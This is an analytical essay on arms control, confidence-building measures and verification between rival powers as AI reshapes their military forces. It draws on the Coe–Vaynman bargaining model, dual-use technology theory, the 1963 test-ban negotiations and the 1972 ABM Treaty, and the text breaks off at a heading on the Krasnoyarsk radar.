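# Verification and confidence-building between rival powers as AI changes their military forces

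## Arms control, confidence-building and what AI changes in military forces

Rival states that cannot settle their disputes can still make war between them less likely. They can agree to limit weapons, which is arms control. They can also take smaller steps, called confidence-building measures, that lower the risk of a surprise or a mistake without changing the weapons themselves, such as opening a hotline or announcing exercises in advance. Verification means judging whether a state is keeping an agreement, and it matters because neither side has much reason to take the other's word. Governments developed these practices mostly during the Cold War, and mostly for missiles, bombers and other large objects that satellites can photograph and inspectors can count. The United States and China are now building artificial intelligence (AI) into how their forces find targets, fly drones and make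 decisions, and much of what AI adds to a force is software, which satellites cannot photograph.

### The security dilemma

Suppose a country that plans no attack buys air- and missile-defence batteries to protect its capital and main airfields. A neighbour's generals conclude that their missiles, which have so far deterred an invasion, would now do much less damage, and that the first country could start a war and expect to survive the retaliation. They order more missiles. The first government knows its own purchase was harmless but sees no harmless reason for the neighbour's, so it buys more batteries. Both countries have now spent heavily and are less safe than before.

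This is the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure, and the other's response makes the first less secure in turn. Nobody in the example has to be aggressive or stupid for this to happen. A defensive purchase and the preparation of an attack can look the same from outside, and a cautious general plans for the worse of the two. Sometimes the general is right, because countries planning a war buy air defences too. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, describes confidence-building measures as tools for managing this dilemma and preventing escalation.

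### Limits, reassurance and checking

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, define arms control as diplomacy that restricts the development, testing, production, deployment or use of particular weapons. They distinguish it from confidence-building, which aims to reduce risk through transparency and cooperation, without agreed limits or reductions. Romansky uses a broader typology that counts arms control and verification agreements as "capability-based" confidence-building measures, alongside "behaviour-based" ones such as hotlines. The narrower usage is more helpful for judging promises because it separates measures that require a state to give something up, such as a cap on launchers, from those that do not, such as a hotline.

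Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963. According to Puscas (2024), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, it consisted of a telegraph cable and a radio link, and the two governments used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 added notifications of naval exercises. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to announce major military activities, exchange information about them and let others observe them, all on a voluntary basis. The Stockholm Document of 1986 introduced the first verifiable measures.

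Most confidence-building measures have had little or no verification. If a measure limits nothing, inspectors have no forbidden weapons to find, and both sides can tell whether a hotline works without an inspection. Inspections that prove good behaviour can also expose weaknesses, and few governments will accept that risk for a measure that restrains nobody. Much of the appeal of these measures is that they demand little, so governments that would never admit inspectors will still agree to send a notification. Puscas observes that in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, states with historically very different aims have all supported confidence-building, each in a way that fits the position it already held. But a government planning an attack could take part just as easily, so rivals can infer rather little from its participation.

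Monitoring means collecting information about what another state is doing, with or without its help, while verification means using that information to judge whether that state is complying with an agreement. A satellite picture of a missile base is evidence of a violation only if an agreement specifies what the base may hold. Fujimoto and Benz describe an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked alike from outside but carried different arrangements of warheads, so inspectors used a detector to measure the neutrons coming from the warheads. Taking the neutron reading was monitoring, and concluding from it that the missile was a legal SS-25 was verification.

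Methods of this kind rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently against an objective standard. Fujimoto and Benz judge that nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers are trying to explain the inner workings of neural networks in terms people can follow, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts across the field would accept as conclusive.

### Why a shield can look like a threat

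Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. According to Fujimoto and Benz, the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union in the 1940s and 1950s and enlarged its stockpile to stay ahead. As the gap narrowed, governments turned to forces that could survive an attack and retaliate. From the early 1960s, the two powers lived with mutual assured destruction, in which neither could win a nuclear war, so neither had a reason to start one.

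A shield can upset this arrangement even if it is far too small to stop a full attack. Suppose Country B has 300 warheads and Country A has a shield that can stop at most 25.

| What happens | Warheads B can fire | Shield stops | Warheads that land on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| B attacks first with everything | 300 | 25 | 275 |
| A strikes first and destroys 90% of B's force | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| A strikes first and destroys 95% of B's force | 15 | 15 | 0 |

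The shield is nearly useless against a full attack, and A's government can sincerely say that it threatens nobody. But the same shield stops most or all of the reply from a force that A has already hit, and B's planners have to worry about that case, shown in the lower two rows. Fujimoto and Benz count better defences, larger weapons and missiles that carry several warheads among the developments that destabilised deterrence and brought on the era of arms control, including the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

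There is also a reasonable case for shields. A government can deter an attack by showing that it would fail, as well as by threatening revenge. A may also really be worried about a third country with ten missiles, but the hardware would look much the same to B whether A built it against that country or against B.

AI first affects the nuclear balance in the gap between 90% and 95% in the table. *ai and isr*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that retaliatory forces survive because they are hard to destroy or hard to find, and that hiding them has been cheaper. The essay takes up an argument by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that new technology is eroding concealment, and adds that machine learning is well suited to picking out a mobile launcher from masses of sensor data. If so, a state can no longer be sure how many launchers and decoys are enough,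 because that depends on the quality of a rival's software. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*, expects this to affect states with small arsenals most. Weaker states that are losing ground might respond by automating the decision to launch, which would be dangerous for everyone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises this possibility and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent.

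### What AI changes in a force

Force posture means the size, location, readiness and operating rules of a state's military forces. Both leading AI powers have announced plans to change theirs. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread autonomous and robotic systems across the services (Navy Times, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, 2026). The Pentagon has 11 such top-level commands and created the last of them, for space, in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). The new command is still a plan, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The Senate would have to confirm its commander, and some of the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation (The National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous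 Warfare Through Project Agincourt*).

Two months earlier, on 30 July, Xi Jinping told a study session of the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo that the armed forces should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually establish an "intelligent military system" (Xinhua's official account, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization*, 2026).

Both governments want AI partly for its speed. WDEF's *U.S. has struck more than 5,500 targets inside Iran, Central Command says* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, said AI tools had cut work that took hours or days to seconds, while people still made every final decision on what to shoot. Cooper was not a neutral judge, because he was describing his own tools in the middle of a war. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool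 to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but it is unclear how much of that pace came from AI and how much from the number of aircraft.

The Chinese evidence comes from simulations and journals. According to a May 2025 report from a university in northwest China, relayed in the U.S. Army's *Where Does the Cyber Arms Race Lead to*, a system built on a DeepSeek model generated 10,000 battle scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human commanders. In August 2026, the major general who heads the Chinese army's engineering university called for AI to automate decisions in real time, according to Sizov's Ukrainian-language report *Chinese Military Confirms the Leading Role of Artificial Intelligence in Future Wars* (2026).

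Speed matters for confidence-building because a hotline helps only if leaders have time to use it. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the extreme case, in which combat moves too fast for humans to control and each military takes people out of decisions because it expects its opponent to do so, even if both would rather keep them in.

The second change is that a force can now improve without anyone building or moving a weapon, which is harder to see from outside. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon, Hegseth ordered officials to get the newest commercial AI models to US forces within 30 days of public release. He also required designs that let engineers replace components "at commercial velocity". The two men preparing the new command wrote in an October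 letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, that they want "a system built to adapt at scale" rather than any one model of drone.

The effect could be large for a defensive system. Suppose A's shield has 50 interceptors and can stop 25 warheads, because its operators fire two at each target to be safe. Tracking software good enough to justify firing only one would, at best, double the shield's capacity, but B would still count 50 interceptors in its satellite images. A force can also get worse without a visible sign. According to Bloomberg (2026), the US military's Maven targeting and command software had Anthropic's Claude model built into it and was in wide use against Iran in March 2026. WDEF reported that the Pentagon told its commanders, in a memo dated 6 March, to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Counting aircraft from orbit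 would not have revealed the model's arrival or its removal.

The same software also serves many purposes. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every US combatant command already uses Maven. Hegseth's January memorandum gave three million military and civilian staff access to commercial models, and it started a separate project to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (a kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it). In July 2026 the Pentagon put one office in charge of drones, the software for flying them in swarms and counter-drone defences, according to the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*. This makes sense as management, but it makes it hard to limit one use without limiting the rest, because a model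 that helps a clerk draft a supply order may also help to pick targets, and an inspector who examined it for one purpose would also be looking at tools for the others.

These changes leave each side less sure of the other's strength. Romansky gives several reasons. Private companies lead the field, which hides a state's progress, and many systems have both civilian and military uses. The models are opaque even to the people who build them, and their military value encourages secrecy. Sizov describes China's programmes as top secret. The owner of a system may not know how well it would work in war either. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a model can do well in development and then, in a real conflict, encounter data unlike anything in its training, and that readiness also depends on whether users understand the model's limits.

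CNAS acknowledged in 2021 that AI-assisted intelligence might instead make military power easier to measure, and some wars less likely. That remains possible, especially for visible things such as launchers and ships, but it seems less likely for software. The sensors that reassure one side about a rival's launchers also help it to target them. Governments may well err towards overestimating a rival's AI, since people tend to overrate new technology, as Schneider, who directs wargaming at the Hoover Institution, warns. A government that makes this mistake will build against a threat that isn't there.

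Hegseth's memorandum shows that the security dilemma already affects policy. He wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future, and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning that a system might do something its users don't intend. Five years earlier, CNAS had warned that fear of a rival could lead militaries to cut testing short, and that this fear could become self-fulfilling. CNAS judged talk of an AI arms race overblown at the time and military spending on AI modest, but in 2026 the Pentagon itself uses the phrase "AI arms race".

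Promises of restraint have to work under these conditions. When one holds, it is easy to give verification too much credit, since two states may keep a limit simply because neither wanted the weapon. Two questions therefore apply to every case, from the 1972 limits on missile defences to the understandings between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in November 2026. The first is whether verification made the promise believable enough for the other side to give up something it would otherwise have built. The second is whether the limit left either side weaker against the other, and whether the two later agreed on anything more.

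## When monitoring makes a promise of restraint believable

Two rivals that arm against each other and end up level would both have saved a great deal by agreeing not to arm, yet such agreements are rare. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) think the real obstacle is that inspectors who learn enough to rule out cheating may also learn enough to help their own side win a war. They call this the transparency–security trade-off. They find the usual explanation, that each side expects the other to cheat, incomplete, because a government that means to keep its word could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked. They use a bargaining model to work out when the trade-off leaves room for a deal.

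### The bargaining model

Two states, A and B, have a dispute over something they can divide, such as territory or influence. B could build new weapons, and A worries that it will. The game repeats in short periods, and each one runs as follows:

1. A either offers B a share of what they are disputing or takes costly action, which could be an invasion, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. Costly action ends the game.
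2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to invest in new weapons. The investment costs money and may or may not succeed in that period.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone finds out at once, and A has to offer B more from then on. If it fails, A may or may not notice the attempt.

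Without a deal, B arms whenever the prize is worth the cost, and A has to accept it or fight. Under a deal, A offers B a better share than it otherwise would, and B doesn't arm. If A catches B arming, A stops making the better offers and both sides act as they would without a deal.

Suppose first that A relies on what it can see by itself, through satellites, spies and intercepted messages. A deal without inspections is then possible if and only if

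δ[λ + τ(1−λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

The symbols mean the following:

- δ (between 0 and 1) is how much each side values the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the probability that B's investment succeeds within one period.
- τ is the probability that A detects an investment that hasn't yet succeeded.
- k is what the investment costs B.
- W is what B could expect from a conflict once it has the new weapons.
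- V is what B gets if A catches it and the deal collapses.
- S is the surplus from the deal: everything there is to divide, now and later, minus what A and B would each get without a deal. It is the most that A can offer B for good behaviour.

The right-hand side is B's expected gain from cheating, and the left-hand side is its expected loss. B loses the reward S if the weapons work, because A then sees them. It also loses S if they don't work yet but A detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ(1−λ).

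An example with invented numbers may help. Let δ be 0.9, so the total to divide over all periods is 1/(1−0.9) = 10. Suppose that without a deal the two would fight, leaving A with 7 and B with 2 and destroying the remaining 1, so S is 1. With its new weapons, B could expect 7 from a conflict, so W − V is 7 − 2 = 5. Let k be 0.05.

| Chance that arming succeeds in one period (λ) | B's expected gain from cheating | B's expected loss if A detects every attempt | Detection probability A needs (τ) |
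|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.90 | about 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | about 0.93 |
| 0.3 | 1.30 | 0.90 | none is high enough |

When λ is 0.1, B's expected gain is −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.40, and A can deter cheating by catching 38% of failed attempts. When λ is 0.2, A has to catch 93% of them. The table changes only λ, and with the other values fixed, even perfect detection is not enough once λ passes about 0.21. The deal is therefore impossible at 0.3.

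Coe and Vaynman argue that if monitoring had no military side effects, some level of it would always support a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Their proofs, in an online appendix, assume that λ and k are very small, meaning that periods are so short that B can make little progress before A responds. The example's λ of 0.3 lies outside that assumption, so the bottom row doesn't refute their result, though it seems to contradict it. It does show how much a deal depends on A being able to act in time. Learning of a weapons programme on its first day is little use to A if B has a three-in-ten chance of finishing before A can act. If A could respond in half the time, with the same stakes, B's chance of finishing first would fall to about 0.16, and A would need to detect only about three in four attempts in each of the shorter periods.

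So when power shifts faster, even perfect detection may not deter cheating. This is a problem for limits on military software, because a new AI model is now meant to reach American forces within weeks, whereas a new battleship took years to build. But most software updates change the military balance very little, and a small W − V makes cheating less tempting. For the same reason, Coe and Vaynman expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons matter far more when the other side has none.

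### What inspections cost

If A's satellites and spies aren't good enough, B can let inspectors in and raise τ. A deal with inspections has to pass two tests. The transparency requirement is the inequality above with the higher τ, except that A may now punish cheating by attacking while B is still open, which changes S and V. The security requirement is new:

1 + δWₐ − k + δ[λW + (1−λ)V] ≤ 1/(1−δ)

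Here Wₐ is what A could expect from a conflict it started while B was open to inspection. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two have already divided, and V is again what B gets without a deal. The deal has to give A at least as much as it could get by using what its inspectors have learned, and B at least as much as it could get by expelling the inspectors and racing to arm. If those two amounts together exceed what there is to divide, no offer can satisfy both sides.

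In the example, A can expect 7 from a conflict if B allows no inspections. Inspections can raise that to about 7.56 before the deal collapses when λ is 0.1, but only to about 7.06 when λ is 0.2. Faster arming therefore makes a deal harder to sustain, because A needs to see more and B cannot safely show as much.

Governments can sometimes choose limits that inspectors can check without learning other secrets. Coe and Vaynman explain the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way. The deal provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested high explosives, because visits to those bases could have revealed targets for a future attack. States can also use information barriers, which are devices that report compliance and withhold everything else, or neutral inspectors, though a state has to believe that the inspectors are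 neutral. Coe and Vaynman's appendix extends the model to two states that can both arm, and finds that a deal fails if the trade-off is too severe for either one.

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three historical settings. The clearest comparison comes from the 1920s and 1930s, when the same governments agreed to limit large warships but failed to limit aircraft and armies. The Washington and London naval treaties did not provide for inspections, but shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one from spies or the press. Aircraft were harder to monitor because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspectors could have helped, as Allied supervision of Germany's disarmament had shown. France insisted on having them, but Britain refused.

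British internal papers explain the refusal. The Admiralty wrote that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers also worried France would discover that Britain's promise to defend it against Germany was close to worthless. This is strong evidence, because the ministers were writing for each other and had little reason to invent a fear of inspectors. The papers also show that inspections can expose a weakness to a friend as well as to an enemy.

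Iraq obstructed United Nations inspectors in the 1990s although it had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also ran Saddam Hussein's personal security, and inspectors wanted to search the palaces where he lived. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials mostly took the obstruction as proof that Iraq had weapons to hide.

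The recordings are good evidence that Iraq feared the inspections themselves. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that without the trade-off Iraq would have opened itself to inspection and there would have been no war in 2003. That is harder to accept, because Washington was trying to overthrow Saddam throughout and Iraq intended to restart its programmes once sanctions ended. Under those conditions, even a government with nothing to lose from inspections might not have accepted them permanently.

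Coe and Vaynman compare two Cold War cases, a failed 1964 proposal to freeze missile and bomber numbers and the first strategic arms limitation agreement, SALT I, of 1972. In 1964 the United States wanted inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. American officials privately decided that they couldn't allow such inspections in their own factories either. By 1972 the two governments could count silos and submarines by satellite, so they dropped inspections and limited launchers instead of the missiles themselves. The comparison is suggestive, but the Soviet Union's position in 1964 could by itself explain the refusal, since Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a note that it was behind and that a freeze would have kept it there.

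The paper's example of a deal with inspections is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted it after narrowing an American demand to inspect any site at any time, which the Americans had come to regard as too risky for themselves. Governments' public statements about inspections are poor evidence throughout this period. The appendix notes that Washington sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

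The arms races in the three settings account for about 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that Coe and Vaynman picked important cases, but it doesn't show that the trade-off caused all of that spending.

### Which technologies are hard to limit

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain the differences with two properties.

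Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use of a technology from a civilian one. It depends on what the object looks like, whether military and civilian versions come off the same production line, how their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can become the other. When distinguishability is low, inspectors need closer access to verify a deal. Integration is how widely a state uses the technology in its forces and its economy. Cheap technologies with many uses spread furthest. When integration is high, granting access is riskier for the state because an inspector who comes to check one item also sees much that the deal doesn't cover.

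| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970. Satellites could verify the early limits. | Warships and combat aircraft. States have relied on their own intelligence or on restricted inspections. |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear fuel. States have accepted intrusive inspections. | Biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement has no working verification. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to belong here. |

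Missiles were not always easy to tell apart from space rockets. In 1962, American intelligence reported that the Soviet space programme and missile force used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known pads above ground. This made missile fields easy to tell apart from space centres, and because long-range rockets did only a few jobs, checking them revealed little else.

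Scholars offer two explanations for why the 1964 freeze failed and SALT I succeeded. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit missiles that had become easier to recognise, citing a 1971 intelligence estimate that stressed the physical differences between the two kinds of rocket. Both changes happened in the same few years and would have made inspections less necessary, so their effects are hard to separate using the historical record.

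Biotechnology scores badly on both properties. The same equipment can make medicines or pathogens, the organisms are microscopic, and the industry is integrated into much of the economy.

The evidence of a military AI system's purpose would lie in its code, and a state that showed this code to inspectors might also reveal the workings of many of its other systems. The American forces could face this problem because, as described earlier, their software is widely shared. Vaynman and Volpe expect the problem to persist even after governments understand what AI can do. They suggest rules about how states behave instead of what they possess. Such rules would require less access, but a state would discover a violation only after the damage was done.

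To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed all 24 technologies with which states have armed themselves in the modern era. Because some changed character over time, this gave 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on both properties and examined what happened when states tried to negotiate limits. Five episodes fell into the worst category, hard to tell apart and widely used: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Of these, only biotechnology produced an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which had serious verification problems from the start.

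Space technology is the most persuasive case because it moved from the best category to the worst. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and the United States was confident it could recognise a Soviet weapon in orbit. The 1967 treaty against placing nuclear weapons there needed no inspections. During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to approach and dock with satellites, which is useful for both repairing and wrecking them. The Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle banned as an anti-satellite weapon, and the Americans could find no acceptable way to prove that it wasn't one. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed. Relations between the two powers also worsened at the end of the 1970s, but the talks had stalled over verification before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the same governments signed another missile agreement in June 1979.

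The test has weaknesses. The ratings are judgements by researchers who knew how the negotiations had ended, and only two of the 29 episodes fall into the best category. AI isn't one of the 24 technologies, so Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion about it is a forecast. They left out anything that merely improves another weapon, partly because such technologies would have given the theory too many easy successes. Their forecast also covers AI as a whole, although a limit on a particular launcher or aircraft that uses AI may be much easier to check than a limit on the software inside it.

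### Three inspections or seven

In the model, both sides know how much detection a deal needs. Real governments have to estimate it, and they can disagree in good faith. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union disagreed in this way in 1963, while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests.

Tests in the air or the sea were detectable from outside the Soviet Union, but a small underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake. The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, from March 1963, described the American view that underground tests below about five kilotons could escape detection. The United States therefore wanted the right to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet Union offered three visits a year, and the Americans asked for seven.

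Washington had earlier treated the number of inspections as a scientific matter. A paper from Eisenhower's presidency, in the human rights organisation ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents, rejected any quota based on "a purely political decision" and demanded one based on detection capabilities. But the Western request had since come down from about twenty to seven. Improvements in seismology justified some of the reduction, and according to the Crimson, critics thought the improvements were so great that insisting on any inspections was unwarranted. By January 1963, the American side was calling inspections a political as well as a scientific necessity and wanted a number that would give every party confidence, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22, among U.S.S.R., U.K., and U.S. Interlocutors*.

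Seismology couldn't settle how many inspections were enough. Suppose that 40 tremors a year remain unexplained, that one of them is a secret test, and that inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one. Three inspections would catch it 7.5% of the time and seven would catch it 17.5% of the time. If the Soviet Union needed a series of four tests to learn anything useful, the chance of catching at least one would be about 28% with three inspections and 55% with seven. Whether three was enough depended on how much the Soviet Union would gain from the tests, how much it would lose if caught, and how much risk the American government was willing to run. Kennedy's officials disagreed about the number, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

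Around June, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, proposed a compromise in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. He noted that about three-quarters of Soviet earthquakes happened in two remote areas, the Kurile Islands and Kamchatka. The United States could accept Khrushchev's three inspections for the whole country and add two for the Kuriles alone. Wiesner judged that this would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere. The Kuriles had no important military installations, so the extra visits would expose little of military value.

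His memorandum also shows that seven was a negotiating position, as the administration had already considered settling for five or six. The two sides were arguing over automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil too. The Soviets had offered three and the Americans had asked for seven, but Wiesner thought the Americans could give up the stations entirely without much loss.

Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had told Khrushchev much the same about the inspections. In a joint message, included in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, they wrote that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". The two sides couldn't resolve it, perhaps for reasons that had little to do with the number. Wiesner couldn't tell whether Khrushchev wanted a ban at all, or whether politics at home prevented him from going above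 three. American analysts thought the Soviet military mainly feared that inspectors would identify targets for a first strike.

On 15 July Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of three inspections, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records. In *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, he refuses to allow a single one and calls the question outdated. The American and British negotiators said they would accept a ban in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without inspections, as a first step. The three governments signed a treaty on those terms, leaving out underground testing.

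### AI as an aid to inspectors

AI can search satellite images far faster than human analysts, follow mobile missiles, and pick out small nuclear tests from seismic records. This should help where poor detection stands in the way of agreements, but Vaynman (2021) argues in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* that a technology can improve monitoring and still make agreements less likely. She asks whether the technology helps a state observe from outside, whether the inspected state can be sure what information the other side is collecting, and whether the technology makes hiding easier.

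AI helps states observe their rivals from outside. A state needs no permission to analyse its own satellite pictures, and because it would take them anyway, using them to verify an agreement creates no new danger. Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely for this reason.

A country that hosts inspections can decide where a fixed camera points and how sharp its pictures are, but it is much harder for it to know what an AI system could extract from those pictures, especially if the inspecting side combines them with everything else it has collected. A detail that was harmless in 1987, such as the timing of deliveries at a factory gate, might now help to reveal how many missiles the factory makes. The inspecting side could try to reassure its host by showing how the software works, but that would give away its own secrets. A cautious government will assume the worst and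 give inspectors less access.

AI also helps governments hide things. Vaynman describes researchers who fooled image-recognition systems with small changes, such as stickers on a road sign, and others who generated false satellite images of real places. An inspected state could use such tricks to disguise a violation, but also to protect secrets that an agreement doesn't cover. Overall, she judged that AI would make agreements less likely. AI has improved a great deal since 2021, which weakens her concern about its strange mistakes but makes spying a greater concern, because better AI can extract more information from the same visit.

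The most prominent attempt to use AI for verification concerns biological weapons. On 23 September 2025, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw this as a real change of tone from a government that had refused to support a verification proposal in 2001 and had been lukewarm since. Russia called the idea brilliant, but Fluegel found that no further action had followed by early December.

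The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by an observer who has attended the convention's meetings for 29 years, reports that the United States then submitted no working paper to the December talks in Geneva. It held a lunchtime event on 15 December, at which the under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, listed uses for AI, such as helping governments fill in their annual declarations, flagging worrying research and screening orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification only in his final paragraph and didn't connect it with AI. The annual meeting of member states lasted only that day, because Russia had blocked its agenda.

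The Biological Weapons Convention's working group, which has verification as one of its seven subjects, continued its talks in 2026. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after an August session the group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference.

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI can help member states compare and interpret information, but can't create a verification regime that they haven't agreed to. They have not agreed to allow access to laboratories, and the United States has its own reasons for withholding it. According to a history of the Soviet biological weapons programme that Coe and Vaynman cite, Washington opposed stronger monitoring in 1991, even after learning how large the Soviet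 programme had been, mainly to keep inspectors away from its own biodefence work.

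## The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is the main precedent for limiting a defensive weapon. The United States and the Soviet Union each promised not to defend its whole territory against the other's long-range missiles, and neither built such a defence in the thirty years the treaty lasted. They avoided most of the problem of access to secret sites by limiting things large enough to see from space.

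Before the treaty, both the Soviet Union and the United States had started work on missile defences. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began installing interceptors around Moscow. The United States responded partly by fitting several warheads to each of its missiles, so that more would get through. In 1969 the Nixon administration proposed a defence with a dozen sites.

### What the treaty limited, and why

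The *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, as published by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed each side two defended areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos. The areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional shield. Each area could have 100 interceptors and 100 launchers, far too few to stop an attack by thousands of warheads. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept the area around Moscow, while the United States kept one around a missile field in North Dakota but soon closed its defences there, judging that they cost more than they were worth.

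Interceptors were harder to count than radars, because a factory could stockpile them indoors and nobody could know how many it had made without visiting. The large radars that found and tracked incoming warheads were better to limit, because a nationwide shield was useless without them, they took years to build, and a satellite could photograph the construction. Both sides worried about breakout, which means leaving a limit quickly enough to gain an advantage before the other side can respond. A state planning a breakout would have to begin with the radars, so the other side would have years to react. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is easier to sustain when arming is this slow.

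The radar rules were therefore the most detailed. The State Department (1972), explaining the treaty to the president, defined a radar's "potential" as its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres. Outside the defended areas and test ranges, neither side could build a phased-array radar (one that steers its beam electronically and can follow many objects at once) with a potential above three million. A radar emitting 30 kilowatts from an antenna of 100 square metres would exactly reach the limit. The treaty exempted radars that tracked satellites, helped to verify agreements or gave early warning of an attack. New early-warning radars had to be on the edge of the country and face outward, so that they could detect incoming missiles but do little to guide interceptors defending the interior.

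Most of the other rules closed off ways around these limits.

| What the treaty banned | Why |
|---|---|
| Defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles | They are hard to count and quick to spread. Weapons in orbit would cover the whole country from the start. |
| Launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload quickly, and interceptors with several guided warheads | A hundred launchers could do the work of several hundred. |
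| Giving air-defence missiles or their radars the ability to stop long-range missiles | Existing air defences, built against bombers, could become a ready-made shield. |
| More than 15 launchers at test ranges | A test range could grow into a working site. |
| Transferring defences to other states or basing them abroad | Part of the shield could stand on an ally's territory. |

The treaty did not limit the computers that ran the defences, and Article VII let each side modernise whatever it was allowed to keep. This mattered little in 1972, because better computers could not have enabled a hundred interceptors to defend a whole country. The omission makes the treaty a weaker precedent today, when so much of a defence's performance can depend on software.

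### Checking without inspectors

Each side checked the other with its "national technical means", the treaty's term for a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which watch a rival without entering its territory. Article XII forbade each side to interfere with the other's sensors, and the State Department gave attacking a satellite in orbit as an example. The article also banned deliberate concealment, although neither side had to change its existing construction practices. A government that camouflaged a new radar would therefore break the treaty even if the radar itself was legal.

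The Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body, met in private to discuss suspicious activity. According to the official American summary of the treaty, every Soviet activity that the United States questioned there either stopped or turned out to be acceptable once more information was available. Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary under Ronald Reagan, thought this record was worthless because, in his view, the Carter administration had settled its complaints by accepting what the Soviets had done.

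The treaty did not restrict laboratory research, because satellites could not see it, and its limits on new kinds of defence applied only from field testing onward. A total ban would have been easier to check, because any test would have been a violation. The Americans did not insist on one for a domestic reason, discussed below.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

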